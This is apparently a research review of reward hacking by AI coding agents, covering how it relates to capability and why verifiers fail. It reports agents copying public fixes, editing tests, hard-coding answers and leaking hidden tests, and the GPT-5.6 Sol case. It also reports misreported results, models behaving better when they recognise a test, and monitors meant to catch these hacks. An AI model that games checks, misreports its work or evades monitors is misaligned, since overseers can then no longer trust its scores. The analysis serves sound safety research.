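Unlike the models in the earlier experiments, the agents of 2025 and 2026 can often reach the verifier, because they run code, search the web and read the files around them. Several teams have compared stronger and weaker agents on the same tasks. Some found more reward hacking in the stronger agents, some found less, and others found that the trend depended on which company had trained the models.

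Most of these studies measure hacking in evaluations, where a benchmark score replaces the reward but isn't used to train the model. A model that hacks a benchmark may well have learned to do so in training, but its hacking rate on the benchmark doesn't measure how often its training rewards failed.

### Looking up the answer

The clearest rise in reward hacking with capability appears on coding benchmarks that reuse old bugs. In SWE-bench Pro, an agent gets a real software project as it stood before its maintainers fixed a bug, and automated tests score the agent's repair. The maintainers' fix is public, so an agent with internet access can copy it.

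In June 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, measured how often a coding agent succeeds by retrieving a known fix. Jain reports the results in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. A judge model read 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. In 63 percent of the successful attempts, Opus had retrieved the fix. It usually found the fix on the web, but in 9 percent of all attempts it took it from the project's version history, which still contained the later correction.

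Cursor then removed the version history, blocked almost all internet access and ran the agents again. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 fell 14.1 points, from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, while the older Opus 4.6's score changed by less than 1 point. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell the most, from 74.7 to 54.0 percent. The table gives results for more models on a second benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, at the highest effort setting listed for each.

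| Model | Open access (%) | Restricted access (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.80 | 80.47 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.00 | 75.20 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.4 |

Over two versions, the Opus scores rose by almost 15 points with open access but by 6 with restricted access, so restricting access removed about 60 percent of the apparent progress. The gap between open-access and restricted-access scores did not widen in this way for OpenAI's GPT models.

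Opus 4.8 copied fixes on SWE-bench Pro more often than the drop in its score without retrieval suggests. Retrieved fixes accounted for 63 percent of its 87.1 points, or about 55 points, but blocking retrieval lowered its score by only 14 points. It could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those problems by itself, so being stuck can't explain most of the copying. It more likely copied because that took less work.

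This is evidence for the narrowest claim about difficulty, that the same reward on the same task fails more often when the agent is stronger. However, the restricted setup also cut the agents off from documentation that an honest programmer would consult, which may explain part of the gap. The model also attempted hacks more often when Cursor told it to keep working without stopping, so the size of the gap depends on the prompt. Finally, the comparison covers only three versions of one company's model.

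Results for Opus 4.6 also show the danger of judging a model by one benchmark. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a September review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a test by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. On an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode, Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80 percent of its attempts.

Whether looking up a fix counts as hacking depends on the intended objective. A programmer who wants a working program would normally be thanked for finding and applying the maintainers' own fix, but copying it defeats a test of how well an agent repairs bugs that nobody has fixed yet. Jain accepts that open access can be a legitimate part of a test and asks evaluators to decide which ability they want to measure. The error was in the setup, which allowed a method its designers hadn't meant to reward. This particular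 error was easy to correct, and SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later history from their environments.

*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) describes a small chess experiment in which a model's behavior depended on one unclear phrase. Hoang told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that the task would evaluate "your ability to play chess", in an environment where the model could run a strong chess engine. Astra used the engine in all 20 attempts and never mentioned it in its final report. Hoang then added a file that defined "your own ability" as what the model can work out for itself, and Astra didn't use the engine in any of five further attempts.

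Clearer instructions do not always prevent cheating, however. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1 percent of all passes involved cheating, such as searching for published solutions. Other prompts explicitly banned cheating, and the strictest listed the forbidden behaviours and warned of automatic failure. The propensity to cheat fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, and some models moved from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, which ambiguous instructions cannot explain.

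### When hacking distorts the capability estimate

Reward hacking can also corrupt the measure of capability it is compared against. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

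| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The three estimates come from the same set of runs, but the highest is about 24 times the lowest. One reason is that few tasks are long enough to separate the strongest models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. When METR left out the cheating attempts, several of the most informative long tasks had no data. METR doesn't treat any of the three estimates as a robust measurement.

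The record rate is a point for those who expect hacking to rise with capability, but only a weak one. METR concluded from other evidence that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models, so its hacking was exceptional while its ability was not. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours without setting that record. METR also believes that prompts and the wording of tasks can influence the rate. (OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.)

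The result is stronger evidence for a different difficulty, the work needed to compute a reward that designers can trust. The automatic score was easy to compute, but it was useless until someone had decided, run by run, which successes were real.

### When honest work cannot pass

Benchmarks and training rewards usually contain a few mistakes. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) adds them deliberately, by changing the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. In the median task from earlier, such a test would require 3 as the median of 3, 1 and 2. The agents were told to follow the specification, not to edit the tests, and to stop if the tests were wrong. An agent that follows these instructions fails every task, so any pass indicates reward hacking.

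GPT-5, the highest-performing model in the study, also hacked the most on SWE-bench tasks with one wrong expected value, at 76 percent. It passed 54 percent of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests contradicted each other, but only 2.9 percent of short programming problems with one wrong value. More capable models generally hacked more on the SWE-bench tasks, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 hacked less than the older and weaker Sonnet 3.7.

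Claude models hacked mostly by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used more varied methods, such as returning an object that evaluates as equal to whatever the test compares it with, or counting the calls to a function so that the function could return different outputs for the same input.

These rates support the narrow claim that the same reward fails more often as agents grow more capable, but only for tasks where the agents couldn't succeed honestly. They don't measure how often agents hack when an honest solution is possible. A low rate is also hard to interpret, because a weak model may decline to hack or may fail to find a hack that works.

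The rates also depended heavily on the setup. On short programming problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate was 92 percent under the loosest prompt and 1 percent under the strictest. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, the prompt mattered less, but an option to flag the task for a human and stop cut the rate from 54 to 9 percent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 percent for OpenAI's o3. The same option reduced Opus 4.1's rate much less. A ranking of models under one setup may therefore not hold under another.

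*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) contains a similar comparison that arose by accident. Agents in the study received 154 hard programming problems with editable test files. Nine of the problems turned out to have faulty tests, such as tests that accept only one of several correct answers. The table counts the problems on which each company's coding agent hard-coded answers to the tests.

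| Agent | 145 sound problems | 9 faulty problems |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex, with GPT-5 | 1 | 4 |
| Anthropic's Claude Code, with Sonnet 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Google's Gemini CLI, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 2 |

Nine problems is a small number, but the difference is large. The agents rarely hard-coded answers when an honest solution could pass, but they did so on about a third of the problems where an honest solution might fail. Errors in the reward therefore caused hacking as well as making it possible.

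Gabor and colleagues also ran a wider set of models, including some from 2026, with identical agent software and found no significant trend in hacking by release date. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the hacking rate fell as the share of solved problems rose. But the problems stayed the same while the models improved, and Gabor and colleagues could not rule out that hacking had merely moved to harder tasks.

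### Harder tasks and different training

Researchers can test that possibility by making the honest work harder while leaving the exploits unchanged. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) did this with 13 models. The tasks were multi-step jobs such as searching logs or building a data pipeline, and each had an honest solution as well as shortcuts. In one task, the agent had to filter a 50-megabyte log, which took about eight steps to do honestly. OpenAI's o3 found a folder of grading data next to the log and copied the answers in two steps.

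Each step had a standard version and a hard one with more data, tighter limits or more hidden checks. An honest solution typically took 12 tool calls in the standard version and 23 in the hard one.

| Model | Success rate (%) | Hacking, standard (%) | Hacking, hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |
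| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |

All 13 models hacked more on the hard versions. For any one model that started at zero, the increase is too small to be statistically significant, but the pattern across all 13 is significant. This fits the earlier toy calculation, in which an agent is more likely to end on an exploit when honest solutions are rare. When Thaman linked steps into longer jobs, hacking also rose sharply at the fifth step, the first whose result the agents could not check themselves.

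This can reconcile some of the conflicting results. A stronger model solves more tasks honestly on a fixed benchmark, so its hacking rate there may fall. If people then give it harder work, the rate may rise again. Thaman's experiment bears on the claim that rewards get harder to write because stronger agents take on more complex tasks. It does not explain Cursor's results, where Opus 4.8 copied many fixes that it could apparently have written itself.

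Success rates alone predict hacking poorly. Opus 4.5 and o3 succeeded about equally often, yet their standard hacking rates were 0 and 11.8 percent. Differences in training are a plausible reason. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and the same initial training on text, but V3 then learned mainly from worked examples and R1-Zero from reinforcement learning. R1-Zero hacked more than 20 times as often, with a success rate only 3.4 percentage points higher. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Rogero cites an experiment by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research that also suggests training contributes to hacking. As o3's training progressed, the model increasingly favoured what the grader would reward over what people wanted.

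Training method is therefore a serious confounder. If developers make models stronger with more reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning also teaches them to satisfy verifiers, hacking will rise with capability even though capability isn't the cause. A developer that trains against hacking can produce the opposite trend. The results for Anthropic's models don't fit any general law about capability. The company's newer models hacked less than Sonnet 3.7 in both *ImpossibleBench* and *EvilGenie*, but its Opus models became more reliant on retrieval in Cursor's study.

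Hacking rates also depend on the environment. Thaman hardened the tasks with measures such as stricter output checks and no access to grading files. For the models tested, this cut the average hacking rate by about seven-eighths, from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. Hardening complicates comparisons over time, since a new model may seem less prone to hacking than its predecessor only because its test was better protected. Thaman expects the benefit of hardening to shrink as models find subtler exploits.

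The benchmark has only 40 task instances per model outside the longer chains, and its automatic rules detect only known kinds of exploit. The large differences between models and between setups are more reliable than the ranking of models with similar rates.

### Hacking or incompetence

The strongest evidence for a fall comes from much larger programs. In May 2026 Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, set agents 30 tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check each feature alone, and the held-out tests combine features as a user would. If $s_{\text{val}}$ is the share of visible tests that a program passes and $s_{\text{test}}$ the share of held-out tests, the gap is

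$$\Delta = s_{\text{val}} - s_{\text{test}}$$

Every model scored close to full marks on the visible tests. The gap was smaller for models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge used to measure capability.

The visible scores were all close to 100 percent, so the gap between visible and held-out scores is almost the same as the failure rate on the held-out tests. Finding that stronger models have smaller gaps is therefore close to finding that they write better software, which makes it weaker evidence about hacking than it seems.

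Two examples show that the gap between visible and held-out test scores includes different kinds of failure. In the C compiler task, an agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program and returned the stored output. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. In the SQL database task, agents often wrote separate code for joining, grouping and filtering tables. Each part worked, but the parts could not pass information to one another. One such database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the held-out ones.

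Both programs count as reward hacking, which does not require intent, but they support different forecasts. A model that cannot yet make the parts of a database work together will probably learn to, whereas a model that stores answers in a table may only get better at hiding it. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare and failures like the database's were much more common. Reward hacking therefore probably falls with capability mostly because more capable models make fewer of these failures.

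To separate a lack of ability from a lack of reward, they also added tests of combined features to the visible set. The gap on the database task then fell from 35 to 9 points, so those agents had been able to do better but the original reward gave them no incentive to. The same change widened the gap by 25 points on the C compiler and made little difference on several other tasks, which suggests that the agents found the work too hard.

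A program can show a gap between visible and held-out tests even if it was not written to pass SpecBench. Claude Opus 4.6 had built a C compiler under human supervision, using a different and much larger set of tests. The compiler passed 97.8 percent of SpecBench's visible compiler tests and 83.3 percent of the held-out ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs, which the compiler accepted when it should have rejected them. The original tests contained only valid programs, so the gap measured an omission in the reward used to build the compiler.

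The gap at the 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, or about 8 points per doubling. If a better model narrows the gap by 8 points, doubling the length of the project would offset the improvement. The worst gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. Size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap.

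The growing gap may partly reflect thinner testing, so it is not clear evidence that more complex tasks need rewards that are harder to specify. The short tasks averaged 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of code, and the long ones averaged 54 tests for 45,600 lines. Adding tests in proportion to the code could make the reward more accurate, but a designer would have to write or generate about nine times as many.

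More search didn't remove the gap either. The compiler agent had earlier written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones, but the search program discarded it in favour of the lookup table, which scored higher. In an earlier study by the same team, on speeding up code for graphics processors, the rate at which agents improved the visible score without improving real performance rose from 26.4 percent after 10 steps of optimisation to 57.8 percent after 100. In this team's work, longer searches increased reward hacking and better models reduced it, although both make an agent stronger.

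### Whether the model recognises a test

The newest models have low measured rates of reward hacking. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Independent tests in November 2026 showed the same for Claude Fable 5.2, but also gave a reason for caution.

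*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tests on honeypots, which are tasks with a deliberately tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 hacked in about 10 percent of runs on average, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5.5, the next lowest. It hardly ever hacked in most environments, and two environments accounted for most of the cases. In one environment, adding a single sentence that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced its hacking rate from 34 to 7 percent. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent.

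If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured hacking can fall while its behaviour in real work stays the same. Suppose a model hacks 30 percent of the time when it thinks a task is real and 5 percent when it suspects a test. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, its measured rate is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 percent. A successor that recognises 95 percent of tests has a measured rate of about 6 percent, although in real work both models still hack 30 percent of the time.

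Other observations of Fable 5.2 are reasons not to take the 10 percent figure at face value. It hacked on a task from an ordinary benchmark with exploitable flaws. In some honeypot runs, it misreported the numbers in its own code so convincingly that peralice at first suspected the grader was raising false alarms. However, the tests took only a couple of days and the large drop comes from one environment, so peralice called the results "very tentative".

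Anthropic's audits suggest that models are recognising tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity linked an awareness of being tested to something the model did, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The paper also points out that Anthropic did not report whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much, so researchers cannot use these figures to correct measured rates of reward hacking.

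Checking whether models mention being tested is not a reliable substitute. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports Apollo's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol was far less likely than GPT-5.5 to say it was being tested. Sol may have recognised tests less often, or recognised them without saying so. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly, since overt hacking is easy to detect. It added that much better behaviour in a future model could be concerning, because the model might have learned to avoid detection.

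### Frequency and severity

Rogero compares several of these studies and calls the results mixed on whether more capable models hack more often. MIRI has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, so one wouldn't expect it to favour this conclusion. Rogero is more confident that hacking is becoming more sophisticated, citing mainly a series of incidents from 2026 in which models identified the benchmark they were facing, decoded its answer key or looked for another route when developers blocked the first. In July, OpenAI agents under evaluation carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to gain an advantage on their tests.

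Incidents like these are relevant to the claim that failures become more damaging. Hacking rates can't test that claim, because an attack on another company and a hard-coded median each count as one hack. The series shows that the worst case is now far worse than a boat going round in circles, but it can't establish a trend by itself, because the later agents also had more tools, longer running times and more access to the outside world.

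In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter check, grading 19 studies on whether each measured what it set out to measure, covered all of it, and had results that would hold outside the experiment. Based on two studies, they rated the evidence for reward hacking as a contributor to loss of control "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the danger. Their assessment covers models only up to mid-2025, so it can't show how Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.2 behaves.

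Their main complaint, that artificial settings may not predict behaviour in real use, also applies to altered tests and honeypots. Rogero cites a study of real coding sessions by the research group Transluce, which looked for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. It found high rates of both and classed nearly 2 percent of the sessions as severe, but that figure doesn't show whether stronger models do this more than weaker ones.

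## When checking an agent's work is harder than producing it

Paul Christiano posed the reward engineering problem in a form that gives the designer almost every advantage. The designer has to turn a record of an agent's behaviour into a reward between 0 and 1, and can consult, as often as necessary, an evaluator who is smarter than the agent and makes good decisions. The problem is to score the record so that an agent seeking the highest reward will also make good decisions.

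Even with this help, the evaluator can give the wrong score. Suppose the task is to draw an original picture, and the agent copies an existing one with a few changes. The agent only has to look at one picture to copy it, but to rule out copying, the evaluator may have to compare the drawing with every picture the agent could have seen. The evaluator may know far more about art, but the agent knows more about how this drawing was made.

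Christiano's main remedy is to show the evaluator how the agent worked. The evaluator might see from a log that the agent opened a certain painting, but the log won't help if the agent memorised the painting in training. The designer could also reward the agent for pointing out similarities between its drawing and the pictures it learned from. But pointing out a similarity that helps the evaluator lowers the drawing's score, so the two rewards conflict. Training the agent to imitate the evaluator's own drawings doesn't avoid the problem either, because something still has to tell an original from a copy.

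Cursor's study of copied bug fixes is a recent example. A copied fix can be identical to one an agent worked out itself, so Cursor had to examine the records of the agents' work to find the copying.

### When the evaluator is weaker than the agent

Christiano's evaluator was at least smarter than the agent. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured what happens as that advantage shrinks. They had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model judge all the solutions without seeing the correct answers.

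The judges recognised correct solutions slightly more often when they came from strong models rather than weak ones, but rejected wrong solutions much less often. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy to spot, whereas strong models tend to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it.

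Suppose the judge accepts 95 percent of correct solutions from either model. Correct solutions then earn an average reward of 0.95, while wrong ones earn 0.32 if they come from the weaker model and 0.83 if they come from the stronger one. The difference that training can learn from shrinks from 0.63 to 0.12. The stronger model may still make fewer mistakes overall, but the reward does much less to correct them.

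In one study, a better judge helped most on problems of medium difficulty. Judges tend to work out their own answer and compare, so on hard problems they reject correct solutions that differ from their own wrong ones. On hard mathematics problems, judges' accuracy levelled off at about 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, even as they got better at mathematics. The models in this study are now old, so these figures are out of date, but newer judges also have to grade newer agents.

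### Three demands on a verifier

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026), which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, argues that for coding agents, checking a solution has become harder than generating one. The team says a verifier should be scalable, faithful and robust. A scalable verifier is practical to run on the huge number of attempts in training. Faithfulness is how much of the user's intent the score reflects. A robust verifier stays faithful on unusual inputs and when an agent is learning to raise its score. In the team's view, each common type of verifier meets only two of these requirements.

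| Verifier | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Yes | No, they cover a thin layer of intent | Relatively |
| Judge models | Yes | Yes | No, a stronger agent can exploit them |
| Human experts | No | Yes | Yes |

This is a rule of thumb. Tests are robust only if the agent can't edit them or look up the answer. Human judges can be fooled too, as when a simulated hand only seemed to grasp its object. The team built four verifiers for different kinds of work, and the results show where each demand is hard to meet.

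The first verifier was a set of tests. The team's software turned bug fixes from public projects into training tasks, keeping a task only if its tests failed on the old code and passed on the repaired code. This filter shows that the tests respond to the fix, but not that they match the instruction. One instruction was only the words "do-while loop", while the tests also required two unrelated operators. Another referred to comments in a private Slack channel. A third described an import error, but its tests checked calculations in plasma physics.

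To filter out such tasks, the team gave a judge model access to the code, the tests and a command line. The judge could tell fairly well whether an instruction was clear, with F1 scores above 90 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 100 is perfect). It was worse at deciding whether the tests matched the instruction, with a best F1 score of 81.19 (76 percent precision and 87 percent recall). To reach that score, it needed worked examples and the maintainers' own fix, which doesn't exist for a problem that is still unsolved.

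Filtering also showed that tasks no attempt had solved were much more likely to be faulty. A designer who sees an agent fail repeatedly may therefore think the task is hard when the reward is actually wrong.

Even with good tests, agents could pass dishonestly. The team had removed later commits from the projects' histories and cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it, but agents still retrieved a ready-made solution in 4.32 percent of attempts. Of those attempts, 72 percent passed, compared with 60 percent of all attempts. When agents tampered with the testing software, they passed only 41 percent of the time, though they may tamper mostly when they are already failing.

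The team therefore added a monitor, which checked each attempt's commands, network access and edits for suspicious patterns and reduced the reward when it found one. After each training interval, a model reviewed a sample of recent attempts for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list of patterns. The table compares agents trained with and without the monitor. A pass is "hacked" if it triggers the monitor and "clean" otherwise.

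| Benchmark | Clean, no monitor (%) | Hacked, no monitor (%) | Clean, monitor (%) | Hacked, monitor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49 | 41.35 | 64.98 | 0.70 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73 | 23.76 | 66.33 | 0.84 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43 | 20.61 | 50.27 | 0.13 |
| Average | 40.22 | 28.57 | 60.53 | 0.56 |

The ordinary test score, which counts both clean and hacked passes, fell from 68.79 to 61.09 percent on average. A designer who looked only at test scores would have chosen the agent that hacked more.

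The fall in hacked passes is partly a matter of definition, because the monitor that penalised hacks in training also classified the passes, and any hack missing from its list would count as clean. The 20-point rise in clean passes may also overstate how much the agent learned, because the unmonitored agent, like Opus 4.8 in Cursor's study, could perhaps have honestly solved many of the tasks it passed by hacking.

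The second verifier graded web pages. A judge model first scored the code and screenshots against a rubric with about 26 items per task. Its ranking of eight models correlated strongly with people's ranking (0.81 to 0.91), but it agreed with people on only 34 to 41 percent of individual comparisons. Agreement on individual comparisons is more relevant to training, because training rewards individual attempts, while a ranking averages over thousands of comparisons. Agents also learned that longer code earned higher scores from judges of this kind.

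The team then had a model plan a series of clicks, scrolls and key presses for each page, which a real browser carried out. A judge scored recordings of the result along with the code. Agents trained on this reward did better on new tasks, and their code stopped growing. The extra check improved both faithfulness and robustness, but the model had to plan all its actions in advance because letting an agent explore each page freely would have been too expensive and error-prone.

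Users supplied the third reward signal. They know what they wanted but seldom give scores, so the team had a model label how users reacted in 535,737 rounds of conversation between professional engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, 76.6 percent of the reactions were neutral, 20.0 percent negative and 3.5 percent positive. Training that used these labels to favour approved behaviour over rejected behaviour raised the success rate on an internal benchmark to 28.1 percent, compared with 14.8 percent for ordinary training on the same conversations. But a user who hasn't noticed a bug moves on to the next request just as a satisfied user does, so this signal, like the judgment of Christiano's evaluator, can miss faults that the person doesn't notice.

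The fourth verifier was an agent that graded whole programs written from a description. The team tested it on 104 tasks with up to four candidate programs each, using the original projects' tests as an approximate standard. At first it often read the code without running it. It sometimes repaired a program before grading it, or excused failed tests. Better instructions helped it pick the best program on 67.4 percent of tasks, up from 57.9 percent, but even more detailed instructions lowered the share to 59.6 percent.

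With Claude Opus 4.7 as the grader, the share was 70.4 percent. Even then, programs it scored at 8 or above, the range meant to indicate acceptable quality, had an average test score of only 0.615. In a separate training experiment, a model trained on programs that passed this kind of filter scored 23.5 on a benchmark, compared with 21.6 for a random selection of the same size. Using all the programs, about twice as many, gave 24.8 without any grading, so in this experiment the grader helped, but less than doubling the data did.

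### Whether every fixed reward fails in the end

The Qwen Team concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". Its strongest evidence is the run without the monitor, in which clean performance dropped sharply late in training while the test score stayed high. A fixed reward that had worked earlier therefore stopped working as the agent learned.

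The evidence comes from one reward in one training run, which is much narrower than the conclusion. A direct test would compare a monitor frozen at the start with one updated throughout, for agents of increasing ability. The team compared an updated monitor with no monitor, so the results can't separate the benefit of the updates from the benefit of having a monitor at all.

The team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it behaves correctly. A verifier can avoid this limit by rejecting every program that doesn't come with a proof of correctness, even though some of those programs are correct.

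Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) found in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* that some faulty rewards remain useful. They trained small models to explain decisions made by access rules, which allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. The models had to identify which features determined each decision. Because the features have only 124,416 possible combinations, a program could compute the true answer exactly, so the researchers could train on faulty rewards and track the true score during training.

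The models started with a true score of 0.731. Training on the exact reward raised it to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. One faulty reward checked only whether the cited features were enough to guarantee the decision. Citing nearly every feature satisfies this check, and the model learned to cite about eight features when three mattered. The reward reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667.

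Another faulty reward didn't distinguish between three similar features, but it still usually ranked better explanations above worse ones. Training on it raised the true score to 0.844 and 0.806 in two runs. A third reward depended only on whether the model made the correct decision. The model earned the maximum reward almost immediately, so it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

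Arunkumar and colleagues could predict these patterns before training by counting how often each verifier preferred the worse of two prepared explanations. Random errors in the reward also did harm, but overly generous verifiers did more harm at the same rate of wrong preferences. The model learned to exploit these verifiers when it could easily do what they over-rewarded. The reward that couldn't distinguish three features is a counterexample to the claim that every imperfect reward fails, but only for 4-billion-parameter models and short training runs. A stronger agent might reach behaviours that never came up in these runs, and the Qwen Team's conclusion depends on that possibility.

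Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) worked out in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* when hacking grows under a fixed verifier. Suppose the tests accept 60 percent of an agent's answers and 10 percent of the accepted answers are hacks, so 54 percent of all answers are correct. Training then raises acceptance to 70 percent. If the hacked share of accepted answers rises to 15 percent, 59.5 percent of all answers are correct, and training has helped. If it rises to 30 percent, only 49 percent are correct, although the reward has improved by the same amount.

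In their model, the hacked share $q$ grows exactly when

$$(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)^\top(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H - \bar s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

$G$, $H$ and $N$ stand for correct, hacked and rejected answers. Each $\bar s$ is the direction of change in the network that most increases the (log) probability of that kind of answer. The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones also makes hacks more likely relative to correct answers. It is negative if that learning favours correct answers over hacks. The second term is never negative, and it increases with the hacked share, so hacking can feed on itself. A fixed verifier therefore doesn't have to fail, but it becomes harder to rely on once hacks are common. (The model assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer.)

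Moya and colleagues also proved that no one can detect the problem from the training record alone, because the same verifier would produce the same record if every accepted answer were correct. Maintaining a reward therefore requires information from outside the record, such as independent audits. The Qwen Team got such information by having a model read how the agents reached their answers.

The monitor's success is a reasonable argument that steady upkeep can make specification manageable, since a model did much of the checking and known hacks almost disappeared. But the hacks the monitor caught left traces in a command log, and a flaw in a program's design may leave none. Showing that upkeep becomes harder as agents improve would require measuring whether each round takes more work than the last. The Qwen Team's experiments don't measure this, so they support a continuing need for work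 on rewards more strongly than a growing one.

### Evaluators that improve with the agents

If the models that help maintain the reward function improve as fast as the agents, people's fixed ability to check work matters less. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed a method based on this idea, called recursive reward modelling. People first train an agent on tasks they can judge themselves. That agent then helps them judge a second agent on harder tasks, the second helps with a third, and so on.

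The helper's task has to be easier than the task it helps to judge. For example, people who train an agent to write novels could use helpers that summarise the plot, follow the characters' development and check the grammar. For Christiano's drawing, a helper could search for similar pictures.

The method assumes that for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. The paper compares this to finding a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start, which seems to be much harder than checking a given route. The paper acknowledges that yes-or-no questions are an exception, since judging a bare answer can be as hard as working it out. It suggests asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to evaluate than to produce.

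The paper left open whether errors accumulate from one agent to the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) studied a related chain, in which trusted models oversee a stronger model that then becomes the trusted overseer at the next step. It modeled oversight as a contest whose result depends on the gap in ability between overseer and overseen, and gave conditions under which the chain works and the best number of steps.

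An example using chess ratings shows why there can be a best number of intermediate models. Suppose the final agent is rated 800 points above the first overseer, but checking is so much easier than cheating that every overseer gets a bonus of 800 points. Overseeing the final agent directly then succeeds half the time. With one intermediate model, each of the two steps succeeds about 91 percent of the time, and both succeed about 83 percent of the time. With 99 intermediate models, each step succeeds about 99 percent of the time, but all 100 succeed only about 35 percent of the time. Without the bonus, even the first intermediate model lowers the chance of success, so the method depends on how much easier checking is than cheating.

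Code review gives some evidence that checking work can be easier than producing it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that reviews code changes at OpenAI. Writing a correct change often takes a broad search, while finding a flaw may take only a few well-chosen checks. The reviewer caught a large share of known serious bugs using a small fraction of the computation that went into writing the code.

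However, when the researchers reduced the reviewer's budget, its performance fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by people. Authors revised their code after 46 percent of its comments on changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, compared with 53 percent for changes written by people. This difference is small and could have other causes. A bigger limitation is that the set of known bugs contained only those people had already found, so the researchers couldn't use it to measure how many bugs both people and the reviewer miss.

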